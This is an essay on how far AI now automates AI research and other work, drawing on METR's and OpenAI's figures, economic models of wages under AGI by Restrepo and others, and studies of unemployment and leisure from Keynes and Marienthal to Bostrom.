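Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that can design better machines, so work on AI matters more to his argument than any other occupation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the figure.

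METR has come closest to an outside check. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that the models had done little fully autonomous research so far. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

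Most of the evidence behind the 80% figure is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of what METR had found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already doubted METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR conceded that its measure relies on easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

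A small experiment supports part of the claim. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR assigned the models at random, the difference is unlikely to come from better programmers choosing the better model. But the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and compared two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

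OpenAI has published more about its daily work, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% completed | 46% completed |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% completed | 35% completed |

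The success rate at least roughly doubled in both groups, but even on the shorter tasks the agents fail more often than they succeed. That is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes this argument from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. He concludes that forecasts built on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI acknowledges that the internal figures may hide some progress, because as models improve, researchers may give them different and harder tasks. Even so, Naam is probably right about what AI can do now. A machine's success at a job's own tasks is better evidence than a test score of whether it can take over that job.

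Success rates also varied widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run the models. Help Net Security reported that, in September, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. Researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones. Asked what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute.

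Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further by giving agents whole projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A later run on one of the papers with another company's model had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to settle whether agents can do this kind of research, and stronger models have come out since. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety rules.

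### Jobs and firms

If machines were already replacing people on a large scale, payrolls should show it. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen sorted occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and followed employment by age in American payroll records. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they found no general loss of work, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

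Remote work could explain some of the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and so are the jobs that people can do from home. If managers hire fewer beginners because beginners are hard to train at a distance, young workers in those jobs would fare worse even if AI had no effect. Comparing exposed jobs that people can do from home with those they can't would help separate the two causes. The first version of the study, in 2025, also found the pattern in jobs unsuited to remote work, which suggests that remote work doesn't explain the whole gap.

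A gap among beginners would matter even if experienced workers kept their jobs, because an occupation that stops hiring 22-year-olds may disappear over a few decades, as Danaher's human computers did. Any such change is at an early stage, since most firms don't yet use AI, and those that do haven't necessarily cut any jobs. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026.

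### How far the assumption holds

The assumption now holds for a growing class of problems that people can state exactly and a computer can check. The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence, because anyone with the files can repeat the check without trusting Anthropic. The assumption fails on METR's tests and in Epoch's office for work that depends on choosing the question or judging answers that nobody can mark right or wrong, though both samples are small and models are improving quickly.

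The most alarming figures are the hardest to verify. The 26% of research that Claude "leads" and the success rates of OpenAI's agents come only from companies that sell the models, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace rests on data that Anthropic will not let outsiders see. If that estimate is right, the models' weakness in judgement may not last long. One OpenAI researcher believes he is still better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but he isn't at all sure how long that will be true.

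## What happens to wages when machines can do every job

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their role as the most important factor of production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors replaced them. The comparison fits AGI best, because workers replaced by a machine that can do everything could move only to jobs that the machine could also do. No such machine exists yet, so economists have to reason from models. They disagree about whether wages would rise or fall, and some think that wages could end up too low to live on.

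### Workers and horses

Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, counted almost 26 million horses and mules in the United States in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up as tractors improved. Numbers fell by 44% from 1920 to 1940, by 46% from 1940 to 1950, and by 57% from 1950 to 1958.

*Learning more from horse employment history*, by an economist who posts on the forum LessWrong as Tim H, describes how work for horses grew after the railways came. The number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, centuries of evidence would have supported the claim that new technology always creates new work for horses. The petrol engine was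 different because, after decades of improvement, it could do nearly everything a horse could, including the new jobs. Economists who expect AI to create new work for people rely on the same kind of record, which comes from machines that could replace people at only some tasks.

Leontief (1979) showed in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that official statistics can hide such a decline. Labour productivity is output divided by the number of workers. If the harvest is divided by the number of horses, horses seem to become more productive each year as tractors replace them. The measured productivity of telephone operators rose in the same way. Handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand operators around 1950 and a few dozen by 1979. Leontief remarked that their productivity would become infinite when the last one lost her job. High output per worker therefore doesn't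 prove that employers need workers.

Leontief also wrote that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a newspaper column, quotes his joke that if horses could vote, they might have got the money they needed from Congress. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital. Votes and property could give people an income, but neither makes their work more useful to an employer.

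### Comparative advantage and the ants

Many economists reject the horse comparison because of comparative advantage, the principle that even a party worse at everything can gain from trade. Tim H quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who call it nonsensical to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in all activities. They are right, because comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a job.

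Tim H shows how the principle applies to horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for every acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer with three acres to plough should therefore have the horse plough one of them, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles.

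But if the extra hauling earns $3 a day and the horse costs $4 a day to keep (both invented figures), the farmer is better off without the horse. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but that job may still pay less than the horse's keep. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* gives this as the reason American horse numbers fell.

Cheaper goods did not keep horses in work either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors left fewer horses to feed. Tim H suspects that other costs, such as stables, vets and the farmer's time, did not fall nearly as much. AI might lower the cost of living far more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping horses. Whether workers could live on their wages would then depend on the price of the things they need that AI does not make cheaper.

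Grace (2023) broadly rejects a common claim among people who expect superintelligence, that it would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. People would gladly give ants honey to leave the house, but they can't offer ants this deal or hold them to it. An AI system could talk to people and make agreements with them. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss another reason for trade. A vastly superior machine would still have to give up one activity to do another, so its owner might gain by leaving some jobs to people.

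This is a good reply to the claim that trade would be pointless, but it doesn't settle how much people would earn from it. An ant might be satisfied with a drop of honey, but a person needs food and a home. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides share the gains, and that very cheap compute would lower the floor under wages. A participant in *Comparative advantage and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that the theorem assumes each side can choose to be left alone. The theorem does not show that machines would gain more by trading with people than by taking their property. The wage models below assume that nobody takes anything by force.

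### An economy that runs on compute

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) works out what human labour would be worth if compute could replace all of it. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His definition of AGI includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, so "compute" in his model also covers the energy they use. He assumes that every job takes a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

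For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute that firms devote to this work, and *α* is the compute that replaces one unit of labour. If 50 people translate documents, replacing one translator takes 10 units of compute, and firms use 1,000 units, the economy gets as much translation as 150 people could do. A job that machines find hard has a high *α*, and a job they cannot do at all has an infinite one.

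Restrepo then divides work by whether it could hold back growth. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, so either the amount of this work or the value of an extra unit must grow without limit. He suggests producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as examples. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. His examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

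As compute grows, firms eventually use it in every bottleneck job, although comparative advantage might suggest that machines would specialise in some and leave the others to people. Suppose AI systems did all the research and people maintained all the power lines. If compute grew a thousandfold, the economy would have a thousand times as much research but no more maintenance. Maintenance would become so valuable that firms would gain by moving some compute to it. The same would happen with any other bottleneck job that only people did.

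This fits David Ricardo's original theory of trade, in which only one of the two countries has to specialise. If one country is far larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative prices. The machines in Restrepo's model correspond to the large country, so the cost of compute sets the price of human work.

### What a worker would earn

Once firms use compute for every bottleneck, wages follow in three steps:

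1. A person who does one unit of work frees *α* units of compute.
2. Firms move that compute to another use, where each unit adds an amount *A* to output.
3. The person has therefore added *A* × *α* to output, and competition between employers makes that the wage.

An employer would not pay a worker more than the price of renting the compute that could do the same work. An employer who offered less would lose the worker to a rival who also wanted to save compute. Suppose the compute that replaces an hour of a plumber's work could otherwise make goods worth $30. The plumber then earns $30 an hour. If the supply of compute grows tenfold, the economy grows about tenfold, but the plumber still earns $30 because an hour of plumbing saves the same amount of compute as before.

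Firms leave some supplementary jobs to people because paying them costs less than replacing them with compute. If a musician's pay rose above the cost of replacing her, a firm would automate her job.

In the simplest case all work is a bottleneck and there are *H* workers, each of whom saves *c* units of compute. Total output is then

Y = A(Q + cH)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy. The labour share equals people's part of the total, *cH*/(*Q* + *cH*). When some work is supplementary, the labour share is lower than this, so the formula gives an upper bound.

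Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If each of 8 billion people counts as 10^17, humanity as a whole counts as 8 × 10^26. The bound then depends only on how much compute the economy has:

| Total compute (operations per second) | Upper bound on the labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 99.9% |
| 10^27 | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.08% |

The table includes everyone, even children, and the bound of 99.9% is so high that workers can learn almost nothing about their pay from it. But the labour share cannot stay high if compute keeps growing. Restrepo puts present capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. The bound would fall to 50% when compute reached 8 × 10^26, about 800,000 times as much, or about twenty doublings. If a brain's computing power were ten times higher than assumed, reaching 50% would take only three or four more doublings.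 Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives 10^18 as the computing power of all human brains combined, which makes people's contribution look billions of times smaller than it is in Restrepo's model.

A labour share near zero does not have to mean low wages. If the economy grows a thousandfold and the plumber still earns $30, she is no poorer, although she earns a far smaller share of the total. Restrepo also extends the model to include scientific research done by machines. Better technology then makes every unit of compute more productive and, by his formula for output, also raises wages. The labour share still tends to zero because the amount of compute keeps growing while the number of people stays the same.

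### The argument that average wages would rise

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. His proof imagines a "no-AGI zone":

1. A small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moves to a zone without AI and works as people did before.
2. The model has constant returns to scale, which means that half the inputs make half the output. The group therefore produces as much per person as people did before AGI.
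3. The rest of the economy loses what these workers added to output, which equals their current wages.
4. Competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers' current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

The proof covers only the average worker. A surgeon may earn a high wage because no other person or machine can do her work. When machines learn the last task that only surgeons could do, her pay drops to the value of the compute she saves. Restrepo describes two ways this could happen. If compute is scarce, firms automate each skill gradually, beginning with the tasks that take the least compute, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are only waiting for the software, they automate a task as soon as they know how, and wages in an occupation can fall suddenly. Lichtenberg thinks the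 present looks more like the second case.

Fradkin, on the podcast, calls the argument from the no-AGI zone ridiculous. The workers in the zone would need tools, materials and somewhere to live, and the AI economy might need the same things. Benzell compares the zone to a forest where anyone can supposedly cut wood and make a knife. If powerful AI takes the wood first, people will have none to start with. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if output depends on scarce resources other than compute and human skill. He expects the harm to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

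### When people and machines need the same land

Scarce land could push wages below the cost of living. In an example with assumed figures, a plot of land receives an average of 10,000 watts of sunlight, and its owner can use it for crops or solar panels.

| | Crops | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight they convert | 1% | 20% |
| What the plot yields | 100 watts of food | 2,000 watts of electricity |
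| What it can support | 1 person | 20 machine workers at 100 watts each |

Suppose each machine worker does as much as one person, so a person's wage equals the value of one machine worker's output, which we can call 1. The twenty machine workers on the plot produce 20. If the panels, the machines and their upkeep cost 15, their owner can offer 5 in rent. A farmer who wants to grow food on the plot must pay the same rent and recover it by selling food to the one person the plot feeds. That person earns 1, so she can afford at most a fifth of the food she needs.

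The machines' owner would outbid her until equipment costs took up 19 of the 20. If factories could turn electricity into food at 25% efficiency, the plot would feed five people, but the rent would still take each person's whole wage. The result depends most on how much power a machine worker needs. If it took more than 2,000 watts to match one person, the plot could not power even one machine worker, and people would win the bidding.

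Her wage might still buy plenty of films and software, which take hardly any land to produce. Averaged across all these goods, her wage could buy more than her grandparents' did and still not buy enough food. Restrepo points out that even with scarce land, the sum of wages and rents would rise. People with enough land would therefore be safe, but she has only her labour to sell.

Nothing like this is likely soon. Solar panels work in deserts where crops do not grow, so machine owners have no reason to bid for good farmland until they have used up the cheaper sites. The example also assumes that governments would let the price of food rise without acting. But it shows that comparative advantage cannot guarantee a living wage, even if AI systems obey every law and pay for everything they use.

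Investment could have a similar effect. Most people need equipment to do their jobs, and investors can choose to fund either that equipment or machines that work alone. In a toy model in the comments on his post, Tim H finds that wages hold up only if technology that helps workers improves fast enough compared with full automation. If the first improves by 1 or 2% a year and the second by 10% or more, investors eventually stop buying tools for people and human labour becomes obsolete. Restrepo's model leaves out this effect because its only capital is compute.

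Benzell nevertheless guesses that there is about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. He expects this even though he thinks it more than 90% likely that labour's share of income will fall a long way, perhaps from 60% to between 5 and 20%.

### The discussants' objections

In *Discussion*, a reply published by the conference for which Restrepo wrote his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept that his results follow from his assumptions but doubt that workers would gain. His proof compares full automation with an economy with no automation. Workers already use computers and earn more because of them, so they could lose by moving from partial to full automation even if the proof is correct. The discussants add that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

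They also question constant returns to scale. Doubling labour and compute would not double output if the economy ran short of rare earth minerals, for example. As people grow richer, they also spend a larger share of their money on things like healthcare and entertainment. Restrepo's model uses a single formula for production and for what people want, so it rules out this shift.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The computing power a dollar could buy from ordinary processors grew by 48% a year in the decade to 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. These figures are old and do not cover the chips that AI companies use, which have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect those chips to meet the same physical limits. If they do, more compute will require proportionally more money, and people could keep their jobs for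 decades because they are cheaper than machines. One analysis they cite found that even if the cost of automation halved every year, employers would still save money for decades by using people for some tasks that computer vision systems could already do.

The objection about compute has more to do with when Restrepo's result would arrive than with what the result would be. The result would fail on these grounds only if compute stopped growing before machines could take over the essential work.

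### Work that only people can do

Restrepo's assumption that every *α* is finite matters even more. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. Benzell's example is a Jewish ritual in which parents pay five silver coins to a man of priestly descent after the birth of a first son. A machine cannot take his place because the ritual requires a man of that descent. Vonnegut makes the same point in *Player Piano* with a crowded bar that has a human bartender.

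Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that combines the skills of the world's best therapists, knows its patient perfectly and never tires. He doubts that many people would insist on a human, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to be cured, but much less so for sport, where a machine that outran every athlete would not satisfy spectators who came to watch people compete.

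The economist Brian Albrecht tries to calculate how much such preferences could be worth in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). He argues that people would end up like horses only if no spending paid for human labour at any point in the supply chain. He supposes that machines take over 85% of the economy and that at least 30% of the remaining spending pays for human labour. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%. If it is 60% now, total pay would match today's once the economy had grown about thirteenfold.

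Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but both percentages are assumptions and either could fall. He takes seriously the economist Philip Trammell's argument that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human services for people's money. Original Coke's share of the American soda market, for example, fell from half to less than a fifth because so many other drinks appeared. Albrecht answers with an experiment in which exclusive ownership raised the value people placed on human-made art by 44% and on AI-made art by 21%. The experiment supports him on art, but it is a weak basis for predicting the wages of billions of people.

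Physical work might support far more of them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the observation that machines often find it harder to move around and handle objects than to do mathematics. He divides work into cognitive and physical parts and combines them in a Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists often use because it gives each input a fixed share of income:

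Y = A × (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

If machines do all the cognitive work but can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a share *β* of total income, so their wages rise with the economy. If *β* = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work would raise both output and physical workers' wages about 126-fold. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, an increase in compute on that scale would eventually leave wages unchanged.

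The result holds only if the essential task is impossible to automate, or if compute stops growing before there is enough of it. If the task is just very hard to automate, machines eventually take it over as compute grows, and the labour share falls to zero. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and workers keep roughly half of all income in between. These dates are not forecasts. The example has only about half a million full-time workers, and it treats a compute figure that Bara earlier gives per second as a yearly amount. Correcting only the unit would bring the second date forward to about six years.

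### People who check the machines

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of doing a task by machine falls quickly as compute grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and attention. Early AI products spread where people could check the output in seconds, as with chat and images. As AI systems take on longer and riskier tasks, checking becomes the limit on how much useful work they can do. Pay then shifts towards people who can judge the results and who accept liability when something goes wrong.

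Catalini and colleagues do not expect this to last without effort. People learn to judge work by doing it first, so firms that stop hiring beginners will have fewer experts later. The employment gap among young workers could be an early sign of that shortage. Experts also turn their own knowledge into training data, much as Rudy Hertz did at his lathe in *Player Piano*. Firms may profit from selling unchecked work, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

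Checking would protect wages only where a person has to do it. Checking formal mathematics already costs little, as the Riemann proof showed, but checking work that has no answer key is still expensive. Using AI to check AI is risky, according to Catalini and colleagues, because the systems may share blind spots. But buyers have little reason to pay more for checked work if they cannot tell it from unchecked work, so demand for human checkers may depend on laws that make someone responsible for errors.

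### What stays scarce

These results differ because they assume different things remain scarce once compute is plentiful. In Restrepo's model, wages hold steady because only compute and human skill are scarce. If the economy also needs something that only people can provide, as in Bara's version, wages can grow with the economy. Scarce land hurts people who own none, because machines can use it too.

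Land is certain to be limited, although machines may not compete with people for it until far in the future. It is much less certain that some essential task will always need a person. Even if one does, it will keep wages up only for the people who can get that work. An economy that needed a hundred million human inspectors might pay them extremely well, while billions of other people competed with machines for all other work.

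## Whether people can live well without being needed for work

Suppose wages fall below the cost of living and governments pay people anyway, as in *Player Piano*. Vonnegut thought such people would have food, houses and television and still be miserable. He returned to such people in *God Bless You, Mr. Rosewater* (1965), a comic novel in which an alcoholic heir, Eliot Rosewater, opens an office in a poor Indiana town and hands out small sums of money, aspirin and kind words. Near the end, Kilgore Trout, a writer of bad science fiction, explains the problem Eliot has been working on: "How to love people who have no use?" In the same passage, which Feld (2008) quotes on his blog, Trout expects almost everyone to eventually become worthless as a producer of goods, services and more machines. He concludes that if we can't find reasons to treasure human beings for being human, we might as well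 "rub them out" (Goodreads, *God Bless You, Mr. Rosewater Quotes*).

The people of *Player Piano* suffer mainly from having nothing worthwhile to do. Trout worries that nobody will value people without work, which a hobby wouldn't fix. His remedy is "uncritical love", but Fiene (2022), in *God Bless You, Mr. Rosewater by Kurt Vonnegut*, points out how hard Vonnegut makes it look. Eliot's wife breaks down after five years of helping, and Eliot later breaks down too. His father complains that the word "love" means nothing when a man loves everybody. Parents love small children who produce nothing, so love doesn't depend on usefulness. But they love their own children far more than other people's, which is roughly the father's point.

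### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected machines to free nearly everyone from need, and he was uneasy about it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the advancing countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century, which requires only about 1.4 to 2.1% growth a year. He expected jobs to disappear faster than people found new uses for labour, but he considered this "technological unemployment" temporary.

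Keynes divided human needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only because they want to be above their neighbours. He thought that relative needs might have no limit, but that absolute needs did, and that people who had satisfied them would turn to other things. Their main problem would then be how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well", rather than how to stay alive.

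Keynes dreaded the end of the need to work because evolution and habit had shaped people to struggle for a living. He expected a general "nervous breakdown" like the one he saw among the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and clean and had found nothing they liked better. He called the rich an advance guard for everyone else, and thought that most of those with "no associations or duties or ties" had failed disastrously at living without work. He gave no figures to support this. The rich people he described lacked ties as well as jobs, so their unhappiness may not have come from idleness.

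Keynes hoped that ordinary people would do better if they shared the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought that would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam", the part of human nature that needs some work to be content. If little work remained, however, sharing it might not provide enough for everyone. A hundred million jobs of forty hours a week, divided this way, would employ about 270 million people.

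Incomes grew as Keynes predicted, but working hours fell much less. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom guesses that people now work perhaps 25% less. They took most of the gain as consumption, and spent much of that on relative needs, which are needs to have more than other people. Two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht can't both have it, however rich they become. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts more blame on distribution, because hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Whichever explanation is right, no country has adopted a fifteen-hour week, so Keynes's remedy remains untested.

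### A town out of work

Marienthal was a factory village about twenty miles from Vienna. Its textile mill closed in 1929, and more than two years later 367 of its 478 families had nobody in work. A team of Viennese researchers studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. They visited homes, collected diaries and meal records, and timed pedestrians from a hidden window. The resulting book, *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, is still the best-known account of what unemployment does to a community.

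The villagers had more free time than ever and did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had bought another village's books. Men who filled in time sheets could remember only a few events between getting up and going to bed. One man's entry for part of his morning was "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers estimated that 23% of families were unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% broken. Resigned families kept their homes tidy and looked after their children but had given up making plans.

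The historian Clavey (2019) traces the study's origins to debates among Austrian Marxists about the future of the working class. But political bias probably doesn't explain the result, because many Marxists expected unemployment to produce revolt, and the researchers found apathy.

Poverty is a more serious complication. Homes in Vonnegut's Homestead have full kitchens, while incomes in Marienthal averaged a quarter of normal wages, and people whose cats disappeared assumed that a neighbour had eaten them. Families with a little more money coped better. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, and broken families had between 19 and 25. People could also lose their relief payments for making themselves useful. One man lost his because he earned a little by playing the mouth organ, and another because he helped fell trees in return for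 firewood. About sixty villagers had left to look for work abroad. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that these were the most energetic, and if so, their absence would make the village look more resigned than it had been.

A comparison of men and women removes some of the effect of poverty, because husbands and wives lived on the same income.

| In Marienthal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at least twice on the main street | 46 of 68 | 5 of 32 |
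| Walked at only about 2 miles an hour | 18 of 33 | 4 of 17 |
| Spent the morning idle, at the club or on minor chores | 80 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

The women had also lost their factory jobs, but they still had homes to run, and they kept their sense of time. This suggests that the men's days lost their structure because nobody depended on how they spent them, and that unpaid duties can structure a day as well as a job can.

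Yet the women wanted to go back to the mill, even those who had once done housework half the night after an eight-hour shift. One twenty-nine-year-old said it was "not only for the money" and that a person stuck between her own four walls wasn't really alive. Her family needed her at home, but she missed other people. A club or a choir might have given her some of that company, but the village had both, and their membership was mostly falling.

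### Lost income and lost role

Later researchers followed the same people for years, which let them separate the effects of losing work and losing income more precisely. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Winkelmann and Winkelmann used a German survey to compare men's life satisfaction when they had jobs and when they did not. Unemployment lowered it by much more than the loss of income could explain. Because they compared the same men at different times, a naturally gloomy temperament could not account for the difference.

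Evidence from retirement weakens that finding's support for Vonnegut. Retired people have no job either, but nobody expects them to have one. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job changed little on average. The unemployed people's days can't have altered much, since they had not been working before, but their standing improved because they were no longer failing to do what others expected of them. A pension may also feel more secure than unemployment benefit, but the result still makes it hard to blame idleness alone for the misery of unemployment.

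Cash payments test something different, namely what people do when they need wages less. OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, ran one of the largest such trials in the United States. It chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes, and the larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, a paper they revised in January 2026, report these results:

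- The share of recipients in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the comparison group.
- Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much.
- Most of the time they gained went to leisure. Time spent on childcare, exercise and self-improvement hardly changed.
- Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second year the difference had gone.

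Working a little less evidently didn't make these people unhappier than the comparison group. The extra money didn't make them happier for long, so income alone may not be enough for a good life, as Vonnegut's chaplain Lasher argued. But $12,000 a year is too little for most Americans to live on, and the recipients knew the payments would end. Most of them kept working. One told OpenResearch that her savings let her be "picky" and turn down bad jobs, whereas the people of Homestead have no jobs to turn down.

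### Where nobody is expected to work

All this evidence comes from societies that expect healthy adults to work. Unemployed people in these societies lose their role and also feel that they have let others down. If machines did all the work, people would still lack that role, but they would have no reason to feel ashamed. Studies of unemployment may therefore overstate how unhappy people would be if nobody worked.

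*Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) offers a partial test. In British survey data, unemployed people felt better when more people in their region or household were also unemployed, and the effect was much stronger for men. Marienthal is a reason for caution, since three-quarters of its families were out of work and most of them were still resigned. But they were also hungry and had grown up expecting to work in the mill. A generation that had never expected to work might do better, though no such generation exists yet to study.

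Leisured classes are the closest precedent for people who aren't needed for work, and their record is mixed. Charles Darwin had family money and never needed a job, and he spent decades studying barnacles, pigeons and the origin of species. His class respected a gentleman who had no employer. But Darwin is famous because he was exceptional, and historians have written less about the heirs who drank. Keynes thought such heirs were typical, though he was judging from people he knew.

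Bostrom thinks societies would have to teach people how to use leisure. He wants a culture that encourages hobbies, sport, conversation and the arts. The philosopher Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, finds this part persuasive. It is plausible, but judging by the Marienthal library, people may stop reading when they have more time for it.

### When no effort is useful

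Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. He distinguishes this from shallow redundancy, in which machines take people's jobs but people can still do useful things. Darwin, for example, did useful work in biology without needing a salary. A person without a job can still train to get fit, study to learn a language, or cook because the family is hungry. In deep redundancy, these efforts become unnecessary too. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep, and an AI system could edit the language directly into her brain.

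Such technology may never exist. Chace, a writer on AI, doubts the premise because every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. But new problems would not make people useful again if machines were also better at solving them.

Bostrom is optimistic about life in a world where people aren't needed for work. People could have far more pleasure than they do now, and they could find it in things that deserve their attention, such as beauty or truth. They could also give themselves what he calls artificial purpose. Golfers, for example, could get the ball into the hole more easily by carrying it there, but they have made using a club part of their goal. No machine can achieve that goal for them, because it includes their own effort.

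The survival of chess, Danaher's example, suggests that Bostrom is right about games. An IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2022 the largest chess website announced its hundred-millionth member, although many of those accounts must be inactive. But most amateurs play in the evening, after a day when other people needed them, so chess is weak evidence that people could fill their whole lives with games.

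Some philosophers would say that a life of games lacks meaning, however pleasant it is. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton summarises it, a meaningful life must produce something of value, and nobody in Bostrom's world could add anything that a machine wouldn't have supplied. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton replies that Bostrom never defends this view against its rivals or explains how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Both criticisms are fair, and many people would also find it hard to accept that admiring a cure for cancer is as good a use of a life as discovering one.

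Raising children is a harder case than golf or science. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that would bring up a child better than its parents could. A golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole harms nobody, but parents who refuse the nanny because being useful gives them a sense of purpose would be giving their child a worse upbringing.

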